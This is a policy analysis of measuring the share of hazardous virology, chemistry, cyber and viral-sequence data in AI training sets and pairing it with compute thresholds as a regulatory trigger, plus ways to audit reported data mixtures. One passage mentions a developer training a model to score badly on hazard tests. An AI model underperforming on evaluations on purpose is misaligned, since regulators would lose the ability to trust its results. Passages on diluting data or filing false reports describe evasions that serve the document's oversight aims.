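Ordinary models can correctly answer many questions about hazardous biology without being trained on unusual data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to several popular open models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of A, scored 65%. OLMo 2 7B scored 58% and Gemma 3 4B scored 52%, while the researchers' own unfiltered model scored 43%.

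The comparison with OLMo 2 is the most informative. According to Gu and colleagues, more than 95% of its training tokens came from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues put more science into their final training stage than OLMo's developers did, to get a high score on hazardous biology, but OLMo 2 still scored 15 points higher than their model. They attribute the gap to OLMo 2's much larger amount of training data and better tuning of its training process. A developer can therefore make up for a lower share of science by training on more data overall.

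Two of the largest developers have taken precautions with general-purpose systems without needing a high domain share to justify them. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain weapons of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Neither company has published a domain share for its system.

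A model can sometimes learn a skill from very little text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases and could still produce some basic French. They suspect that very capable models might pick up dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses, but they haven't tested this.

Pretraining is also only part of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main stage was all web text, while academic papers and encyclopedia articles made up about 30% of the final stage. A report on the main stage alone would have left out this concentrated scientific text. Reporting the domain share of each stage separately solves this for ordinary text, but not for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards successful answers. A model could become much better at planning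 experiments this way without training on any new virology text, and its domain share would hardly change. Later fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the original data.

A model with access to a search engine can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers point out that such a model probably adds little, because a person with the same search tool could also find the paper. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring for a model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which most people could not do in the same time.

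O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open models safe and will not remain effective as models become more capable. For the same reasons, a low domain share will become less reassuring over time.

### Biological sequences

The link between data and skill is strongest in models trained on DNA or protein sequences. A language model can learn some virology from news reports, textbooks and online discussions, but a sequence model can learn about viral genomes only from sequences. Public databases also label most sequences by species, so a developer can often calculate a domain share from the labels and avoid most of the sorting errors that affect text.

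Evo 2, the best-known example, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). NVIDIA lists versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. For safety reasons, its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

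The exclusion had a clear effect. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter version's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations change human viruses. The average correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Models trained without such exclusions did better. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing these models, concludes more generally that a dataset's composition shapes what a model can do, and that outsiders cannot easily judge a model trained on data they cannot inspect.

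Model size doesn't seem to make up for the missing data. *ViroBench* (2026) tests how well models write the protein-coding parts of viral genomes. On short sequences, Evo 2's 1-billion-parameter base model had a match score of 26.9, and its 40-billion-parameter base model scored 27.2. However, all eight Evo models in the comparison scored between 25.6 and 27.3, so the test may be too hard to show differences between them.

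The pattern also holds outside virology. The first Evo model was trained on the genomes of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 genomic models and found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo came last on four kinds of task. One was finding the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages, a process that is common in animals and plants but rare in bacteria. This result fits Evo's training data, although the model's design may be partly to blame, since it was the only one of its kind in the comparison.

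A model can learn something relevant to a domain even when that domain's share of its training data is zero. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal representations held information useful for predicting the properties of human viruses, although the model's ordinary output did not reflect it. Viruses share features with one another and with the cells they infect, so the genomes left in the training data probably supplied some of that information.

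False alarms will come mainly from defining the domain too broadly. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral genomes, so its share of viral data would be close to 100%. But only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans and 1% infect any mammal, and the paper assesses the biosecurity risk as low. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, another model specialised in viruses. A rule that counted all viruses would flag both models, along with most tools for studying the viruses of bacteria. If the reporting form had separate entries for viruses that infect humans, viruses that infect other mammals, and all other viruses, a regulator could see which of these models needed a closer look.

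A domain share is most likely to miss a dangerous capability when a developer builds a specialised tool on a general model. Viral proteins made up about 1% of the training data for ESM-1b, a protein model, according to *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*. Other researchers used ESM-1b to build EvoMIL, which predicts which hosts a virus infects. They reported a score of 0.93 for recognising viruses that infect humans, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Some of the test viruses may also have been in ESM-1b's training data, so the true score could be lower. Even so, someone who knew only the 1% figure would not have expected a tool like this.

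### Chemical and biological text

For language models, the share is useful mainly for comparing models of about the same size. A regulator who knew that most models with 8 billion parameters had a virology share of around 0.05% would have good reason to ask about B. They would learn very little from seeing that share in D's report.

Most false alarms will come from models built for legitimate work that requires extensive knowledge of the subject. An assistant for vaccine researchers or hospital laboratories would have a high share of virology in its training data, and a test would probably confirm that it can answer virology questions well. The share cannot show who will have access to the model, or whether the model can help with practical laboratory work as well as answer questions. A narrow definition of the domain would reduce these alarms but not remove them, because it would still cover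 some papers that vaccine researchers need to read.

Large general models will account for most of the misses, followed by models that gained their skills after pretraining or can search for what they don't know. A filtered model may also know more than its share suggests, if the filter missed harmless-looking text that teaches the same things. Chen and colleagues found that when they filtered more aggressively, their models mainly got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. The hazardous and ordinary parts of these subjects therefore overlap, though a careful filter could remove some of the hazardous part without measurably harming the ordinary part.

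The evidence is better for biology than for chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* covered only biology, and Anthropic reported one combined result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That result doesn't show whether filtering works as well for chemistry as for biology. It might work less well, because textbooks and industrial manuals explain many of the principles behind dangerous chemicals without mentioning weapons.

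An unusually low share can also be informative. OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). The company has not disclosed how much it removed, but measuring the domain share before and after filtering would show this. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large AI companies have the resources to filter their data this way but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

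### Cybersecurity

A domain share is least useful for cybersecurity, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. To find a security flaw, as to fix an everyday bug, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. A developer could remove every document about hacking from a dataset and still train on hundreds of billions of tokens of source code, which would teach the model most of what it needs.

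This argument rests partly on how the work is done, since none of the filtering experiments above tested cyber skills. The researchers chose subjects whose hazardous knowledge they could separate from everything else. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the data, and found that it did much less to stop models from complying with harmful requests in general. Skill at finding flaws in software isn't a set of rare facts either. In a post about its research on controlling access to dual-use skills, Anthropic warns that some of them may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Cyber skill is a likely candidate.

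A narrow definition that counted only text about attacks would miss many of the most capable models, but would still flag some with specialised data, including those built for security teams, which need to read about attacks to stop them. A broad definition that included all source code would flag nearly every general-purpose model and every coding assistant. A high share of attack-related text is still a reason to ask a developer what the model is for, but a low share is almost no evidence of whether the model could break into a computer system, so a regulator has to test the model to find out.

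## How to combine a domain share with a compute threshold

For models trained on text, the best way to combine the two signals is to multiply the domain share by the training compute. A regulator could use the product, domain compute, to flag B and D without flagging A, and a developer could not reduce it by adding harmless data. This measure would still miss C. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences need a different trigger, because data on dangerous viruses is so scarce that a model can train on all of it with very little compute. The only US rule that combined compute with the composition of training data did not account for this, and it also left out most models that mix biology with other subjects.

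### The American threshold for biological models

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models in general and 10^23 FLOP for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, the computing cost would be about $70 million at the general threshold and $70,000 at the biological one. Both thresholds were temporary, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with more detailed conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

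The order did not define "primarily". It was also unclear whether small biology models were covered. The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. The temporary thresholds applied to "any model", but the developer of a small protein model could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply.

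Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compares nearly a hundred models with the rule. The clearest case above the biological threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for biological sequence models was growing 8 to 10 times a year, but later put recent growth for the largest protein language models at about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 21 months.

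The rule probably missed Galactica-120B, a scientific language model from Meta. Its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and its data included two large biological databases, but most of the data was text.

A developer could have avoided the rule in the same way with a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens, so its developer could include all of these sequences and 86% of the data would still be something else. Dilution would have worked for smaller models too. For example, xTrimoPGLM's developers could have added slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. This would have doubled their compute, but the data would no longer have been mostly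 biological.

The DNA model Evo 2 came out a month after the order ended. By the rule of thumb, training the 40-billion-parameter version took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the biological threshold. All of its training data was biological sequence, so its developers would have had to report it under the order, even though they had left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi as a precaution.

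The developer of a model trained only on viral proteins would probably not have had to report it under the order. According to Epoch AI's review, the protein database UniProtKB has 252 million entries, 2% of them viral. At 200 amino acids each, the viral entries come to about a billion tokens. Training a billion-parameter model on all of them ten times would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, around 1/1,700 of the order's threshold. The order's category was too broad and its threshold too high for the data that matters most.

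The order also did not say whether someone who fine-tunes a model should count only their own compute or include the original developer's. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* explains that the developers published Evo 2's parameters, code and dataset, so anyone can continue the training. Researchers have done this with sequences from viruses that infect humans, and the fine-tuned model was better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses.

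### What "primarily" means for a mixed model

Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 for scientific work by continuing to train Qwen3-235B, an existing language model. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), this extra pretraining used 5 trillion text tokens, more than 2.5 trillion of them scientific. The model uses 28 billion of its 241 billion parameters for each token, so this stage alone took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the biological threshold.

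Whether the data was "primarily" scientific depends on which training stages are counted. Science made up just over half of the extra text training. The next stage combined text with images and used about 250 billion tokens. The laboratory labels 30 billion of these, or 12%, as scientific. The plain text in that stage came from the same science-heavy collection as the extra text training, so including it would raise the figure. Counting Qwen3's original training would lower the scientific share. If, for illustration, Qwen3's developer had used 20 trillion tokens and 4% of them were scientific, science would make up 3.3 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens across both text stages, or 13%.

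None of these figures would have put Intern-S1 under the American rule, because the rule counted only biological sequences. The model's scientific data covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and materials as well as the life sciences, and much of it is ordinary writing about those subjects.

A report avoids the problem if it gives each stage a separate line and defines the domain narrowly. Developers of scientific models may already have much of what they need to measure a domain share. The laboratory trained classifiers to find relevant web pages for each of the six fields, which raised the proportion of on-topic data from about 2% to 50%.

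*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a newer model from the same laboratory, with 397 billion parameters and an optional 4-billion-parameter "memory" for biology. The developers trained the memory separately and left the main model unchanged. Both predict the next token, and a small program sets the weight of each prediction. The memory raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.9 to 60.3. A report on the main model would omit the memory's training data, so the reporting duty should cover any trained part that a developer supplies with a model.

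### Other rules and proposals based on training data

China already limits the share of "illegal and unhealthy" content in each data source. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, tells companies to check a random sample from each source, such as a website, data supplier or public dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal and unhealthy, the company may not use the source. The company must sample again after collection and drop any source that is over 5%. A 2024 technical document of the same name also had a 5% limit. It dealt with biological and chemical weapons separately, in a passage telling companies to watch for long-term risks.

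A share of 5% is much easier to measure than A's 0.05%. A tool with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would report 5.45% for a source exactly at the limit. But a limit on each source would work badly for virology. Every virology journal is far above 5%, so no developer could use these journals, even for a model like A. B's developer could collect the same 80 billion tokens from general websites where virology made up 1% of the text, all of which would pass.

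A proposal from US and UK researchers would classify biological data by what a model could learn from it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access |
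| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The levels rise from plain sequences to data linking a sequence to what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns most about a dangerous trait from data on that trait. They admit this could be wrong, since several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone.

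The controls would apply to newly created data and to whoever holds it, so they would not directly affect AI developers. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which could depend on the quantity of data as well as its type. Several of the same researchers also argued for controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026). One of them, Jassi Pannu, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. An official version of the levels would give developers a common list of risky data.

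The closest proposal for AI companies is in Belfield (2025). *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* suggests that frontier developers report how much biological sequence data their pretraining data includes, along with the model's expected compute and capabilities. They could share this publicly or only with a trusted body such as their government. If the reported information seems inconsistent, the government can ask why. Early notice would also give outside testers time to prepare. Developers can usually estimate what the data will contain before training because they have to choose the data mixture first.

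The *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft safety policy hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, already uses training data as a trigger. It is a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier. Such a company can rely on inexpensive tests as long as its models score below set limits on general ability and on hazardous skills, and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the company must run fuller evaluations and add safety and security measures.

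The template describes special training as training on biological data "more so than a typical large language model", without giving a percentage. If A's 0.05% is typical, B and C would fail this condition, while D would probably fail the condition on general ability. The combination would therefore flag all three models that deserve a closer look. But companies rarely publish their domain shares, so nobody outside them knows what is typical. A year or two of confidential reports would give a regulator that baseline.

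### Four possible triggers

A regulator could use a domain share in at least four ways. The limits in this table are examples. The last row assumes that all four developers licensed their virology papers from the same publisher, and that the publisher's collection is on the regulator's list.

| Trigger | Example limit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold for high shares | Over 10^23 FLOP and over 0.5% | No | Yes | No | No |
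| Domain tokens | Over 10 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Domain compute | Over 10^21 FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listed datasets | Any use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Setting a lower compute threshold for models with a high domain share is closest to the American rule. With a share limit of 0.5% instead of "primarily", it would flag B. It would miss D, but D is already above the general thresholds. It would also miss C, which is over the share limit but used too little compute. The regulator could include C by lowering the compute threshold to 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $700 at Heim and Koessler's price, but a great many hobby and student projects would then have to measure their data.

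The sharp cut-off also makes this trigger easy to avoid by dilution. B's developer could get the domain share below 0.5% by adding slightly more than 8 trillion tokens of harmless text, which would cost about $270,000 in extra computing.

A limit on domain tokens prevents this by flagging B and D at 10 billion tokens. But a developer with an ordinary share of 0.05% would also reach 10 billion once it trained on 20 trillion tokens in total, whatever the model's size. The limit would also treat 10 billion tokens in a model like C the same as 10 billion in a model like D, which has 400 times as many parameters and can learn much rarer facts. No single limit would suit both text and sequences, because 10 billion tokens is low for virology text but ten times the size of UniProtKB's entire viral protein collection.

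The list of datasets has a different purpose and is most useful for sequence models. Domain compute, the remaining trigger, is the best of the four for text.

### How domain compute works

Since the domain share is domain tokens divided by total tokens, and training compute is about six times parameters times total tokens, multiplying the two cancels out the total number of tokens:

domain compute ≈ 6 × parameters × domain tokens

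This makes it roughly the amount of arithmetic that the developer spent on the hazardous text.

| Model | Training compute | Domain share | Domain compute | Relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.05% | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 500 |
| B | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1% | 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 20 |
| A | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 |
| C | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4% | 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.25 |

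Domain compute ranks D first, B second and C last, even though C has the highest share. The calculation of reach from Gu and colleagues' experiments also ranked D first and B second, but it put C well above A. That calculation probably overestimated C's reach, while domain compute may underrate C because it doesn't account for C's concentration on one subject. No experiment has tested which ranking of A and C is correct.

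A limit on domain compute works like a compute threshold that falls as the share rises:

compute at which a model is flagged = limit ÷ domain share

With a limit of 10^21 FLOP, a model would reach the trigger at 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute if its share were 0.05%, at 10^23 if it were 1%, and at 2.5 × 10^22 if it were 4%. The share has no cut-off, so a developer gains nothing by moving just below a particular value.

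Choosing the limit is harder. If a regulator wanted models with an ordinary share to reach the limit exactly at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the limit would have to be 0.05% of 10^25, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and B would be just below it. A limit low enough to flag B would also flag every model with an ordinary share above 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP of total training compute.

Meta has not published the virology share of Llama-3-70B's training data, but if it was 0.05%, the model's domain compute was about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly as much as B's. Anyone has been able to download Llama-3-70B since 2024, so by this measure B would add little to what is already available, except that B is small enough to run on much cheaper hardware. A regulator would need to review the limit regularly against the best models that people can already download. Otherwise, the limit would soon flag many models that add no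 new risk.

Domain compute works well when someone modifies an existing model. The person who trains A on another 76 billion tokens of virology uses too little compute to become a provider under the EU's one-third rule. But all of that compute goes to virology, so the domain compute is 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, well above the example limit, even without counting the original training.

However, domain compute is only as accurate as the domain share. If D's developer reported the raw output of a sorting tool without correcting for false flags, domain compute could be about twenty times too high. Like the share, it also misses most of what a model gains from reasoning training or a search engine.

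### Finding the models that domain compute misses

Three of the four example triggers miss C. A regulator could ask every developer above a very low compute level whether more than 1% of its training data comes from the hazardous domain.

C's developer could answer this without much work. A sample of 2,000 passages would contain about 80 on virology. The sorting tool would flag about 91 passages, including 19 false alarms, and an expert could read those in an hour and a half. The estimated virology share would be 4%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, which is clearly above 1%. For a full check of 100,000 passages, the expert would have to read about 4,560, which would take nearly two weeks, even though the model cost under $1,000 to train.

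For sequence models, the regulator could use a list of datasets. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, with reported training compute ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. It concludes that progress depends more on data than on compute. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that purpose-built biology tools still beat large general ones on specific tasks. A compute threshold would therefore miss many of the best specialised tools.

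A list would be practical because many of these models use the same few databases. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI found information on training data, 93 used UniProt and 38 used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. If GISAID were the only database on the list, the regulator would flag under 4% of the models. Adding UniProt would flag many more, most of them built for harmless work on proteins. The regulator could use the Biosecurity Data Levels to choose what to list. Any use of level 4 data could flag a model, while level 1 data would count only above a set quantity.

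The flag should also carry over when someone fine-tunes a model that was trained on listed data, even if the fine-tuning data is harmless. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of another, and 58 of these build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

A list would be much less useful for text. In the example, it flags all four models because each developer licensed the same papers, so it cannot distinguish A from B. If the developers had taken copies of those papers from Common Crawl, the list would flag none of the models.

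### What should happen after a flag

The regulator should respond to a flag by first asking questions, because many flagged developers will have good reasons for their data. It could ask B's developer what the model is for, who will be able to use it, and whether the company plans to publish its parameters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists other information that developers could provide about biosecurity, including how they optimised a model for particular biological tasks, how well it did on tests, and whether they check the identity of users who want access to its riskier abilities.

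If the answers leave any doubt, the next step is to test the model. The METR template suggests giving people without technical expertise harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Some people would have the model's help and others would not. If those with the model do no better than those without it, the model's high domain share matters much less.

Lasting security duties should depend on the test results. Under the American order, by contrast, a developer whose model crossed either threshold immediately had to report its training plans, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. This burden was reasonable for a company spending $70 million on computing, but heavy for a university laboratory with a protein model.

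A flagged developer should keep its model's parameters private until the tests are finished, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The regulator should have to respond by a deadline, so that a small company does not wait for months, and the developer should have a right of appeal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends both protections for scientists whose data comes under its controls, partly because US committees that approve access to genetic data have sometimes taken months.

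The EU rules already require D's developer to test the model and keep it secure. The flag would mainly give the regulator a reason to make sure those tests cover virology in depth.

### The case for testing every model instead

A regulator could test models directly instead of examining their training data. A test comes closer than any token count to measuring what matters, which is whether a model can help someone cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes this approach. It sorts biological AI into tiers by capability and then evaluates which tier each model belongs in. It also considers how people use a model, which a domain share does not measure. Protein design counts as a moderate risk on its own, but a higher one if the user can also order synthetic DNA or the system can run experiments by itself.

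For language models, simple tests are also cheaper than measuring the data. An 8-billion-parameter model can answer a few thousand multiple-choice questions on virology within hours, without any experts, whereas an expert would need about four days to check the flagged passages for B's report. Anyone can run the same test on a model with published parameters, even if the developer doesn't cooperate. If every language model above 10^23 FLOP could get either a composition report or a multiple-choice test, the test would be the better use of money.

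But a multiple-choice test covers only knowledge. Trials that compare people working with and without a model take weeks and need many participants, so a regulator could not run them on every model. The domain share can help it choose which models to put through trials. The share is also available before training, when the developer can still remove data or improve security, while a test has to wait until at least part of the training is done.

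A regulator can also use the share to identify suspiciously low test scores. If B scored no better than A on virology questions, the regulator could check whether a safeguard was suppressing B's knowledge or whether the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test. A low score from A would not raise this suspicion. If D scored high despite its ordinary share, the score alone would justify a full evaluation.

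Testing is least established for sequence models. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's newer database have any reported evaluation of dangerous abilities, and about two-thirds of those are frontier language models, which leaves about nine biology models out of more than a thousand. Many of the developers are university groups with no experience with such testing, but they know which databases they used. Until better tests exist, the most practical way to decide which of these models an expert should examine is to ask whether a model was trained on listed virus data.

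## How to check that a reported mixture is true

A regulator with access to a developer's training data can check a reported domain share by sampling passages at random, and 1,000 passages are often enough. It is much harder to find out whether the developer left data out, because the missing text would not be in the sample. Some methods can detect missing data, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models.

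### Two ways to file a false report

Suppose B's developer wants to report a virology share of 0.05%, like A's, instead of the true 1%. It could list all of its data but describe most of the virology papers as general biology. Or it could leave 76 billion tokens of virology out of the report. An auditor can catch the mislabelled papers by reading the listed data, but needs other evidence, such as the model itself or the records of its training, to catch the omission.

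The developer could also misdescribe its data by listing harmless text that it never used. Falsely reporting an extra 72 trillion tokens of novels would cut B's reported share to 0.1% without the expense of actually diluting the data.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, ask whether a developer really used the data it disclosed (precision) and whether it disclosed all the data it used (recall). They consider recall very difficult to verify unless the auditor already knows which data to test for. They also sort disclosures by how much access they give:

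| Level | What the developer provides | Example for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the datasets | The statement that 1% of tokens are virology |
| 1b | Information on how it obtained the data | The name of the publisher that licensed the papers |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about whether a document is in the data | Whether the data includes a particular influenza paper |
| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample of passages |
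| 2c | All of the data | The full 8 trillion tokens |

The EU's public summary, California's statements and a reported domain share are all at level 1. Shen and colleagues say an auditor needs a large enough random sample or the full data to check how well a dataset represents a population. The same applies to a domain share, because it is also a proportion.

They find three gaps in current disclosure rules. The specification gap is between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The enforcement gap is between the legal duty to disclose and any effort to make sure companies do so accurately. The impact gap is between having accurate information and anyone acting differently because of it. Requiring a domain share would narrow the specification gap for hazardous data, but it would make enforcement more important, because a figure such as 0.05% can be false, which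 a phrase as broad as "scientific text" almost never is.

### Testing the model from outside

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. A regulator could try this on published virology papers without the developer's help.

Membership inference works poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. One reason is that these models are trained on a huge amount of text and go through it only a few times, so a single document has little effect. Another is that text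 outside the training data can overlap with text inside it. A virology paper left out of B's training data may share whole sentences with papers that were included.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tests a stronger method that compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. On models with up to 1 billion parameters, the method did better than guessing. But in practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would pick the training text less than 70% of the time. Training many reference models the size of B would also cost far more than training B did.

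The results improve when the tester combines many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that the approach works on large language models only when this is done. A regulator could therefore test hundreds of papers from one journal together. It would also need similar papers that the developer definitely did not use, which are hard to find. Papers published after the training date cover newer topics, so the test might detect the difference in date rather than whether the developer used the papers. Puerto and colleagues warn that most apparent successes in this field come from shortcuts like this.

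Even a perfect test would cover only the papers the regulator thought to try, so it could not measure a domain's share of the training data. It is more useful for contradicting a specific denial. If B's developer said it had used nothing from a certain journal, a strong result on hundreds of that journal's papers would justify an audit.

### What a tokenizer reveals

A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, contains some information about the proportions in the training data. Many companies publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

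Developers usually build a tokenizer from a large sample of text. The program starts with single bytes, which are roughly single characters, then joins the most common adjacent pair in the sample into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, and the finished tokenizer lists the merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this order reveals what was in the sample. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon and a line break at the 52nd step. That pair is common in computer code and rare in prose, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

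Each merge gives a rule about the mixture. The pair that the program joined must have been at least as common, across the whole sample, as every other pair available at that step:

sum of (category's share × frequency of the joined pair in that category) ≥ sum of (category's share × frequency of any other pair in that category)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sample contains only English prose and code. The pair "th" appears 25 times per thousand characters in prose and 5 times in code. A semicolon followed by a line break never appears in prose and appears 15 times per thousand in code. If the program joined "th" first, then:

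25 × prose share + 5 × code share ≥ 15 × code share

Since the two shares add up to 100%, prose must be at least 29% of the sample. The pair "wh" appears 8 times per thousand in prose and once per thousand in code. If the program joined the semicolon pair before "wh", the same reasoning shows that prose can be at most 64%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The frequencies come from other samples of prose and code, so the rules never fit perfectly, and a computer looks for the mixture that breaks them least.

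Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of five categories. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for human languages and 0.06 for programming languages. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for sources of mostly English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers, because those sources share most of their vocabulary.

An error of 1.3 points is larger than B's entire virology share. Virology papers resemble other biology papers more than books resemble web pages, so the error for virology could be even larger. The method also needs comparison text that closely matches the original. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 points when the researchers took frequencies from Wikipedia instead of general web pages.

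The result also describes the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23% of the tokenizer's data. They suspect Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers also often reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and Meta extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3. If A and B used the same downloaded tokenizer, the method would give the same answer for both.

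### Taking a random sample

With access to the training data, an auditor can draw passages at random and have an expert count how many are about virology. The expert should read every passage, because a sorting tool's false alarms would swamp a share as small as A's. The number of passages needed to estimate a share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, is:

passages ≈ 1.96² × (1 − share) ÷ (share × 0.2²)

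| Model | True share | Virology passages expected in 1,000 | Passages needed to estimate the share to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.5 | 190,000 |
| B | 1% | 10 | 9,500 |
| C | 4% | 40 | 2,300 |

Measuring A's share this precisely is impractical, since reading 190,000 passages at a minute each would take an expert more than a year and a half of full-time work. But an auditor only has to check whether the reported figure is badly wrong. Suppose the developers of A and B both report 0.05%, and the auditor investigates further if four or more passages out of 1,000 are about virology. The auditor would wrongly suspect A about 0.2% of the time and miss B about 1% of the time. Reading 1,000 passages would take around 17 hours.

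An auditor needs to check more passages to catch a smaller lie. If B's developer reported 0.5%, the auditor would need about 3,000 to keep the risk of each kind of mistake at 5%.

The auditor has to choose the passages, using random numbers that the developer cannot predict. The auditor should also apply the regulator's definition of virology, so that the developer gains nothing by relabelling virology papers as general biology.

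However, the developer controls which files the auditor sees. If B's developer kept 76 billion tokens of virology in a separate folder, the sample would support the false figure of 0.05%. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, can help a little. If the developer had to submit the hashes before training, it could not remove virology papers after learning of an audit, but it could still hide the extra folder from the start. To rule that out, the auditor has to connect the files to the finished model.

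### Checking the training records

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to make that connection. One of the uses they list is checking whether a developer hid training data from a forbidden subject. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer fingerprints every item of data and combines the fingerprints with a random number into a code called a seed.
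2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will see the data. Changing a single item would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot later invent another dataset to fit the same training run.
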